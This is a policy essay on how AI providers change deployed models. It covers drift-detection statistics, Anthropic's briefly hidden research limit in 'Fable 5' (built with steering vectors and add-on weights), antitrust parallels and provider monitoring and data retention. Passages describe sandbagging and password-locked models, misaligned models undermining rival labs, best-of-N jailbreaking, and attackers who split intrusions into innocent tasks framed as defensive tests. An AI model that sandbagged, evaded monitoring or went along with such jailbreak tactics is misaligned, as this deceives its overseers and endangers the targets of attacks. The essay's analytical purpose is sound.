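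InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users' symptoms varied widely because each of the three changes affected different people at different times. Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the problems, partly because many used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The API was unaffected, so a startup that managed its own system prompt and reasoning history avoided all three changes. Developers who built on the Agent SDK, a toolkit that shares parts of Claude Code, were affected. Using more of the provider's software saves developers work but exposes them to more of its changes.

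In Fable 5's case, Anthropic made the change on purpose. After the model's suspension in June, Anthropic brought it back with stricter filters on coding and cybersecurity requests. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a short news item, says that the filters can also catch ordinary debugging. It cites the Apex Sway benchmark, on which the model scored about 10 points lower overall than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring software systems.

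A developer that pinned Fable 5 in June therefore got a different product in July under the same name. Users may have been safer from misuse but worse off when they needed help fixing a security hole, and the benchmark doesn't measure either effect. Customers knew about the filters, so they could at least retest the model. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) points out that when an intervention is hidden, as some of Fable 5's reportedly were at launch, a customer can't tell whether the model is weak or the provider has deliberately limited it.

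The first three of these episodes all affected first-party products, so the episodes give no sign that providers protect their own apps from bad updates. But they may not be typical, because complaints from the provider's own users helped to expose all three. A fault that affected only API customers would produce fewer complaints, and those customers' users would probably blame the startup first.

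### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that the model has changed. Outsiders have to compare many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this comparison as a standard statistical test. The auditor calculates how unlikely the observed answers would be if the provider were serving the advertised model.

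For an open-weight model, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the API's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for this case, including for providers that serve a compressed version of a model to save money. Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so customers can only compare the API's current answers with answers they saved before the change.

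Suppose a startup finds that 1% of its assistant's answers are unsafe, and wants to know if a later change raises this to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power). The number of prompts it needs for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, p₁ is the old rate of unsafe answers and p₂ is the new one. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. With p₁ at 0.01 and p₂ at 0.02, the formula gives about 2,300 prompts per version. The startup would expect about 23 unsafe answers from the old version and 46 from the new one. With only 100 prompts per version, it would expect one and two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

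| Rate of unsafe answers | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

At a cent per prompt, including judging the answer, a test of 2,300 new answers costs $23. Running it every day would cost about $8,400 a year and produce around 18 false alarms even if the model never changed. The startup could avoid these by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then need more prompts.

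Changes that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. If a fault affects 16% of requests and raises their rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 2%, the overall rate rises only to 1.16%. Detecting that increase would take about 65,500 prompts per version.

*API-TAIL* (2026) studies a similar problem, where a dishonest API answers some requests with a cheaper model. An honest company may run the right model on different hardware or with different settings, and a test can wrongly flag this as cheating. *API-TAIL* therefore counts an audit as valid only if it flags each honest API in the evaluation no more than 10% of the time, and reliably stays within that limit when the auditor repeats the calibration with new samples.

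The earliest work compared test scores. In 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested. The following year, they found large changes in behaviour between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI had openly labelled these as different versions. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day for 40 days, until its creator stopped because it cost $5 a day.

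### Tracking token probabilities

A cheaper method is to compare token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, the model will still usually answer "yes", but the returned values will show the change immediately.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this in the following way:

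1. They send the API a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for one token, with its log probabilities.
2. They repeat this, because the numbers vary slightly from one request to the next even when the model hasn't changed.
3. They calculate each token's average log probability in an earlier and a later set of responses, then average the differences between the two sets.
4. They mix the responses together, split them at random many times and repeat the calculation. If random splits almost never produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

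Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so their average is 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.08 or more, the chance of seeing a difference this large without a real change is about 0.3%.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it ranked the altered one as more changed 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares longer answers. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, while the other two methods would cost $332 and $146.

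Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 API endpoints (each a particular model offered by a particular company) from 10 companies for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which other companies host. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, although a version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure did. The researchers contacted some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

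This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its monitored models stable. But an auditor can learn from the test only that the output has changed, and a faster server can change the output as easily as new training can. The test also misses changes that matter for safety. The letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so a provider could make that classifier much stricter or weaker without affecting the result. The same applies to routing rules that send only certain kinds of request to another model.

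Customers also can't use the method everywhere, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring customers who use GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to request at least 16 tokens per query, which makes monitoring more expensive. Providers have a reason to restrict log probabilities, which help competitors copy a model and have revealed details of its internal design.

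Newer methods need only the text a model returns. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two tokens, because even a small change in the model can then change the visible answer. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only approach, and its developers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 companies. But an auditor has to find suitable prompts for each model and may need new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same set of ordinary prompts for all models.

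A developer could run one of these cheap tests every hour and run its own safety tests when it detects a change. It would still need to run the safety tests regularly to catch changes in classifiers. Before testing, it should check its contract, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage outside testing.

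### Google Shopping

The best-documented case of a platform changing its system to the disadvantage of rivals comes from web search. Google launched its own price comparison service, Froogle, in Europe in 2004. It did poorly, and Google acknowledged in a 2006 document that it "simply doesn't work". From 2008, Google began showing its own shopping results in a box at or near the top of the search page.

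Rival comparison sites had to compete in the ordinary results, where Google's ranking adjustments pushed them down. One adjustment, the 2011 Panda update, targeted sites with little original content. Google said such changes improved search for users, which is plausible, since comparison sites mostly repeat information from shops. But Google's own service did much the same, and Google didn't apply the adjustments to it. The European Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results.

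To establish this, the Commission examined 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, along with Google's internal documents and traffic data. It also had to show that position itself affected clicks, since rivals might have received fewer clicks simply because they were worse. Results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, while the top result on the second page received about 1%. In experiments, moving the same site from first place to third cut its clicks by about half.

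Traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom since the conduct began there. After certain demotions, traffic to some rival sites suddenly fell by 85% there and by up to 92% in Germany.

In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024, almost 14 years after the Commission opened its investigation. The Commission found that Google had acted abusively by demoting rivals while giving its own service a prominent place and exempting it from the same rules. It did not object to Google's ranking algorithms or to demotions in themselves.

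The case concerned competition, and nobody measured an effect on safety. But its method would suit an investigation of an AI provider. Investigators could compare how a new classifier or routing rule treats the same requests from the provider's own app and from a rival's product. Anthropic differs from Google on this point because it also applies Fable's classifiers to its own product, Claude Code. Outsiders could see and save Google's search results, but a provider's classifier settings and routing rules are hidden. An investigator would therefore depend much more on the provider's internal records and on answers that developers had saved before the change.

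## Limits on rivals that are justified by safety

Google defended its demotion of rival shopping sites by saying it improved search results. An AI provider can give a stronger reason for treating a competitor worse, namely that full service would be dangerous. Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on help with building advanced AI models. Apple and Google had already made similar arguments about phones and cars, and courts and regulators accepted some and rejected others.

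### The hidden limit in Fable 5

In the 319-page system card it published with Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the passage, which Anthropic soon replaced.

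When Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology classifiers sent a request to a weaker model, the user could find out. With this limit, Fable 5 would keep answering, and the user wouldn't know that the answer was worse than usual. The card gave three examples of methods for limiting answers this way.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Suppose a researcher asks why a training run slows down when spread over 4,000 chips. The provider's software could add a line telling the model to give only general advice. The researcher's records would show the original question and a general answer, but not the added line.

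A steering vector changes the model's activations, its internal numbers. To make one, engineers might run the model on a set of expert answers and a set of vague ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract the expert average from the vague one. The result, v, points from expert towards vague. While the model writes, they add some of it to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the changed list, and α sets the strength of the change. If two of the activations are 2.0 and 1.0, the matching numbers in v are −1.0 and 0.5, and α is 0.5, the new values are 1.5 and 1.25. A large model has thousands of these numbers at each step. If α is too high, the model writes nonsense, but a moderate value can make the answer less useful while keeping it fluent.

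Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The most common version replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The add-on is small enough that a provider can load it for some requests and not others, so two customers who ask for the same model by name can get answers from different weights. Doing this would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to keep a model's weights fixed for as long as its ID exists.

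It is difficult to weaken one skill without side effects. In the card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase these signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own traffic affected could be much larger. If together they sent 1% of all requests, the limit would weaken 3% of the answers they received, and if they sent 0.1%, it would weaken 30%.

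Readers also can't tell from the estimate how many of the affected requests were really about frontier development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are about frontier development and that the classifier catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 200 of the other 999,900, it will affect 290 requests, or 0.029% of the total. That is close to Anthropic's figure, and more than two-thirds of the affected requests would have been flagged by mistake.

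### The reversal

AI researchers began protesting within hours of the release, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the limit visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

The revised system card, dated 11 June, treats frontier development like the other restricted topics, with a visible fallback in Anthropic's apps and an open refusal in the API. The next day, Anthropic suspended the whole model because of a US government order, which Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* describes as an export-control directive. The hidden limit was therefore in use for about two days, so it had little time to damage anyone's research.

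Hiding a limit like this can make it harder to evade. Users who see a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, but they may not realise that a mediocre answer is the result of a limit. The same argument applies to limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where evasion could do more immediate damage, yet Anthropic had made those limits visible from the start.

### Would helping rivals be dangerous?

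Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would help other developers build powerful AI systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule mainly restrains developers who are willing to follow it. Anthropic argued that using classifiers would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it.

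This argument works only if Fable 5 makes a real difference to AI research, and the evidence for that at launch was modest. METR (2026), an AI testing organisation, ran Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it made poor choices in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

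Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. After using Mythos 5 extensively before release, it said the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. It also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI. These findings don't rule out the danger, because a tool can speed up research without replacing anyone.

The case had become stronger by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Outsiders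 can only partly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, the same reason it gave for the limit in Fable 5.

The argument also requires that rivals can't get equal help elsewhere. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so the limit matters most to developers that don't, such as open-model labs and universities. In Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks. Opus 4.8, which these developers could fall back on, scored 13.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. The scores are only a rough guide because the tasks weren't specifically about training AI models, but they suggest that the visible limit would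 slow a rival down without stopping it.

The argument is weakest on safeguards. Anthropic says it worries about developers whose safeguards are worse than its own, but a classifier's only input is the request. If a lab with an excellent safety programme and a lab with none asked the same question about training infrastructure, Anthropic would restrict both. Its classifiers also can't distinguish developers who will use the answer to build a dangerous model from those who will use it to study how training goes wrong.

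### Would the limit protect Anthropic's lead?

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the limit would do the opposite of what Anthropic intended. Goldman quoted him as saying that Anthropic, which he considered the leading lab, would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening the model for anyone else who tried to do the same. In his view, the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

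Anthropic's researchers very probably work without the limit. The system card presents the limit as a safeguard on Fable 5, compares it with an "unsafeguarded model", and describes employees using Mythos 5 for work that included a study of how to steer AI models. The later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up would also be surprising if Anthropic's staff had to stop whenever they asked about training infrastructure.

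Suppose AI makes Anthropic's research 1.9 times as fast, while a rival limited to an older model works 1.5 times as fast (the second number is invented). After a year, Anthropic would have done nearly five months more research than the rival, measured at the pace before AI. If Anthropic is the more careful of the two, it could use that time to make its models safer before anyone catches up, though limiting the rival doesn't commit it to doing so.

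Fable 5's limit is closer to a rule for protecting a lead than to one for slowing careless developers, which would exempt those that could show they had good safeguards. The limit applied by topic, however careful the developer, and Anthropic justified it partly by its ban on developing competing models. One section of the system card calls the first version "competitive use safeguards". The limit wasn't purely commercial in design, though, because it targeted the kinds of work needed to train very large models and didn't restrict most AI development.

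In an earlier post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model to build frontier systems, even if some of those reasons were competitive. He called the original version of the policy a serious mistake, which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried about the damage to trust and wrote that the policy gave new force to the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. If more people come to believe this, providers will find it harder to get support for restrictions that are necessary.

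A coding startup's users and Claude Code's users would face the same restriction, so the limit did not favour Anthropic's applications over its customers'. It disadvantaged the companies that compete with Anthropic in training models. Those companies increasingly include Anthropic's customers, because coding companies such as Cursor have begun to train their own models.

### Damage to outside research

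A hidden limit can make a researcher's results wrong, while a refusal leaves a gap in them. Suppose a university team uses Fable 5 to write code for two ways of distributing a training run. The classifier flags only the second, and the model writes slower code for it. The team measures both programs correctly and concludes that the first method is better, although Anthropic's intervention caused the difference. Repeating the experiment with Fable 5 would probably produce the same error.

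In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best models in an underhand way and called Anthropic "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the policy would harm medicine, because research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease may also involve building AI models. Anthropic had aimed the limit at a few kinds of engineering, so most medical projects should have been unaffected, but a medical team that set off the classifier by mistake would have had no way of finding out.

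Hidden limits also interfere with tests of AI models, including tests meant to warn of dangerous abilities. Suppose Fable 5 can solve 60 of 100 AI research tasks, and a hidden limit affects 30 of them, cutting its success rate on those from 60% to 20%. An outside tester would get a score of 48 and underestimate the model. With a visible fallback, the tester could set the 30 tasks aside and find that Fable 5 solved 42 of the other 70, which is 60%.

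Testers had to deal with visible fallbacks when they evaluated Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a choice between a "pure" score, meant to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, and a "practical" one, which included refusals and fallbacks. In Claude Code, testers had to search a separate log to find out which answers came from Opus. This was inconvenient, but it let them measure how much the safeguards lowered performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

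The hidden version could also have made it harder to detect sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5 covers the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. If a rival lab had found Fable 5 writing oddly poor training code, it could not have known whether the model was doing this by itself or Anthropic had weakened it as a matter of policy.

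### Fable 5.2 and limits built in by training

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are again the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas where Fable is more restricted. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a vetting programme.

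METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based its conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. METR did the evaluation under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

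The speedrun result is relevant here because it involves training a language model, though on a far smaller scale than the work Fable 5's limit targeted. The version METR tested was strong in this area despite any limits it had. Customers who use Fable get a different configuration, so the result doesn't establish how well Fable 5.2 does the same work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models in general are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

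A provider can also build a limit into a model by training it to refuse certain research tasks or do them badly. This has different effects from a classifier that acts on individual requests. No software flags the request, so the provider can't easily notify the user. The limit can spread to similar tasks that the provider wanted to leave alone. It also restricts the provider's own staff, unless they keep a version of the model without it.

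An evaluator testing such a model needs to tell whether it is unable to do a task, refuses to do it, or can do it but underperforms. Refusals are usually obvious from the answer, but the other two can look identical. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the skill back without the password. A skill that returns this quickly was probably there all along, because a model that never had it would normally need much more training.

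Customers of a closed model can rarely run this test because they can't retrain the model freely. They depend on the provider to say which skills it has limited and to give an evaluator such as METR a version without the limits. The provider should also say which work it tried not to limit. Making AI systems safer may require many of the same skills as making them more powerful, so a broad limit could hold back the research that Anthropic most wants other labs to do.

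### How OpenAI and Google treat the same risk

OpenAI and Google also regard AI that speeds up AI research as a possible danger, but their published 2025 plans focus on what happens inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, lists AI self-improvement as one of three main areas of concern. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. At that level, the framework mainly requires stronger security, to make the model harder to steal.

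Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety review before large-scale internal use of a model with advanced AI research skills, and before some public releases. This addresses Howard's objection about Anthropic, because the rule covers Google's own researchers.

Google's efforts against distillation are closer to Fable 5's hidden limit. In February 2026, its threat intelligence group said that Google used real-time defences that could degrade models trained on Gemini's outputs. Such a defence works better if the copier doesn't notice it. An honest customer whom Google mistook for a copier would be in the same position as a researcher using Fable 5 in its first two days. A contractual ban on developing competing models, by contrast, is disclosed to customers in advance and doesn't alter the answers they receive.

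### Apple's security defence in Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 because iPhone users could get apps only through Apple's store. Apple replied that this restriction protected users from malware and fraud. After a trial in 2021, the judge accepted this as a genuine reason. Apple combined automated checks with human reviewers, who could catch scams that software alone might miss.

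Epic proposed a less restrictive system like the one on Macs, where people can install programs from outside Apple's store and Apple scans many of them for malware. The judge found Epic had not shown that this would protect iPhone users about as well without costing much more. An appeals court agreed in 2023, adding that Apple's closed system gave buyers a choice, since those who preferred a more open one could get an Android phone.

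But the judge also ordered Apple to let developers tell users about other ways to pay. Apple responded in January 2024 by charging a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through outside links, and by showing users a full-screen warning before they left the app. In April 2025, the judge found Apple in contempt of court. Internal messages showed that employees had chosen wording for the warning because it sounded frightening. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, though it left open the possibility that Apple could charge some commission.

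The same judge thus accepted a security argument for one Apple rule and rejected a protective explanation for another, because the evidence about each rule differed. Apple's app review plausibly protected users, and Epic couldn't prove that a looser system would work as well. But Apple's own records suggested that it had chosen the payment warning's design to discourage people from paying elsewhere.

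### Other challenges to security and privacy claims

The US government and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of illegally maintaining a smartphone monopoly. They claim that Apple cites security and privacy when this helps its business and neglects them when it doesn't. One of their examples is that Apple blocked an outside app that offered to encrypt messages between iPhones and Android phones. Those messages were not end-to-end encrypted, although messages between iPhones were. In June 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case because the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation, but did not decide whether Apple's security defence was valid.

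European regulators have gone further on App Tracking Transparency, a privacy rule that Apple introduced in April 2021. The rule requires an app to show a prompt asking for permission before it tracks a user across other companies' apps and websites. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the rule in March 2025, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €98.6 million that December.

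Both authorities objected to how Apple's system worked, not to giving users more privacy. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law by itself, so outside developers had to show a second one and ask for the same permission twice. The French authority also found the choice lopsided, because users could refuse in one step but had to confirm their consent. For a time, Apple treated its own apps more leniently by not asking users to consent to its own data collection. The Italian authority concluded that Apple could have protected privacy equally well with a single prompt. Apple disputes these findings and says its own apps don't track people across other companies' services.

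Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018, the Italian company Enel X asked Google to make its app for finding and booking electric car chargers work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to create a template for this type of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million in 2021, pointing out that Google Maps competed for the same drivers.

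On 25 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside developers can break the law by refusing to connect a new app, even if the app can survive without the platform. The company may refuse if the connection would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. If the only obstacle is that no template exists, the company has to create one within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate fee. The court left it to the Italian courts to apply these rules to Google's refusal.

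### A five-part test

Taken together, the cases suggest five questions to ask when a provider restricts a competitor in the name of safety:

1. Is the risk real? Apple could point to malware and fraud, and the court in Epic's case believed it.
2. Does the limit fit the risk? A second prompt asking for the same permission did little for privacy.
3. Does the owner's product obey the limit? The French authority found that Apple had spared its own apps.
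4. Was a milder measure available? Epic failed to prove that there was one, while the Italian authority found that a single prompt would have been enough.
5. Did the owner disclose the limit? The courts did not make this a separate requirement, but Apple's internal messages decided the dispute over payment warnings, and a customer can't challenge a limit it doesn't know about.

| Question | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the change |
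|---|---|---|
| Is the risk real? | Plausible, but Anthropic was uncertain how severe it was | The same, with stronger evidence by November |
| Does the limit fit it? | Partly: it covered few topics but ignored developers' safeguards | Partly, for the same reason |
| Does Anthropic obey it? | Its apps did, but its researchers very probably didn't | The same |
| Was a milder measure available? | Yes, a visible fallback | Possibly, access for vetted researchers |
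| Did Anthropic disclose it? | In the system card, but not to the user affected | Yes, each time it applied |

The launch version fails most clearly on the last two questions. Anthropic replaced it with a visible limit within about two days, so a milder measure was evidently practical. The company deserves some credit for describing the hidden limit in the system card, since outsiders might otherwise have taken months to discover it. But a general notice in a long document couldn't help a researcher decide whether to trust a particular answer.

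The visible limit is much easier to defend. Customers know when it applies and can switch to another model, and researchers can keep the affected answers out of their results. The main remaining problem is that it treats careful and careless developers alike. Anthropic already vets organisations that want fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and biology, and it could do the same for AI research. Anthropic expected the limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the number of applicants might be manageable. Ideally, someone outside Anthropic would judge the applications, because otherwise Anthropic would decide which of its competitors were careful enough to receive its best model.

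For Fable 5.2, the first question is easier to answer in Anthropic's favour than it was in June, because METR has found signs that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. But that evidence comes from inside Anthropic, so it also makes the third question harder. If this ability is dangerous enough to withhold from other developers, Anthropic's own use of it needs strict controls too. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than other developers', as Apple argued that its review of apps was better than the alternatives. A court would ask for evidence, and so far Anthropic has shown outsiders only part of it.

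The same questions would apply to a limit trained into Fable 5.2 or a later model. Anthropic would have to disclose which skills it had reduced, because users would not be notified when the limit affected an answer. To judge whether the limit fits the risk, evaluators would have to test both the restricted skills and the related ones that Anthropic meant to leave intact. They would also need to know whether Anthropic's researchers use the same model or keep a more capable version.

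The result of such a test can depend on who has to prove what. In the American case, Epic had to show that a less restrictive system would work about as well, and it lost on that point. Under EU law, once a regulator has shown that a dominant company's restriction harms competition, the company generally has to justify it. An AI developer would find the American burden especially hard to meet, because the provider has the classifier, the records of flagged requests and the unrestricted model. Without access to these, the developer could show that it received worse answers but would struggle to prove that a milder limit would have been just as safe.

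## Who sees and uses the monitoring data

In such a dispute, a developer would need the records of flagged requests, which come from the provider's monitoring system. Providers keep these records because they can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. But if the provider sells a competing application, the same records describe a rival's product, including its instructions to the model, its users' requests and its growth.

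### One request through the monitoring system

When a startup's coding assistant sends a request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the startup can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for the user who made the request. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It asks developers to hash the username or email address first, which converts it into a string of characters that is hard to reverse.

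A classifier rates the request's risk, and if the user seems to be breaking the rules, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. OpenAI also writes an abuse monitoring log by default. According to OpenAI, the log may contain the prompt, the response and information derived from them, such as the classifier's results.

A second system, described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, for example before deleting data or sending it elsewhere. The review runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish a harmful action before OpenAI stops the conversation.

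People usually read API conversations only after an automated system flags them. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says authorised employees may assess flagged prompts and answers from the Gemini API. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, for its most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for a reason such as a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

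If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days. Google may ask a developer by email what it is doing, limit its access or suspend it. Google gives suspended developers a link for appeals.

### How long providers keep the data

| Service | What the company keeps by default | For how long |
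|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Claude API, most models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and responses | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Flagged prompts only | Up to 90 days |
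| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Two Anthropic documents differ on whether the company keeps API content by default for most models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says Anthropic deletes it within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default. The first document adds that Anthropic may keep the safety scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years.

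Customers with a zero data retention agreement avoid most of this storage. Anthropic may still keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and it can exclude specific models from a customer's zero retention agreement with written notice. OpenAI must approve each customer for zero retention, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow its rules.

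Google's ordinary prompt logging covers customers on its standard terms but not cloud customers with a negotiated master agreement. A large company can therefore get more privacy than a startup using the same Gemini model.

### Why providers want to compare requests

On 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30-day data retention for both models on every platform, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. The rule now also covers Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and their Mythos versions. It applied to businesses that used Claude Code with zero retention too, so Anthropic did not exempt its own coding product.

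One of Anthropic's reasons is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 versions have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of at least one success. An attacker who spreads the attempts over ten companies' products sends only 30 to each, which may not alarm any of the developers. Software that judges each request separately and then deletes it can't link the hundreds of refusals to one another.

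Providers can look for such patterns without storing all the text in readable form. For one restricted Gemini model, Google creates "anonymized shingles". Shingling generally means cutting a text into short overlapping pieces so that software can measure how many of them another text shares. "Open the file and print it" and "open the file then print it" each contain five pairs of neighbouring words. They share three of the seven distinct pairs, or 43%. Two unrelated requests would usually share almost none. Software can compare hashes of the pairs instead of the words themselves, but someone could still recover common phrases by hashing likely guesses.

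Stolen credentials are another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials. Requests made with them come from a legitimate account, so only a change in the account's usual behaviour reveals the theft.

The best evidence that this kind of monitoring works comes from Anthropic's own coding product. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they were doing defensive security tests. After detecting the activity in September, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. This would have been very hard if it had deleted each request immediately.

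### What the 30-day rule cost

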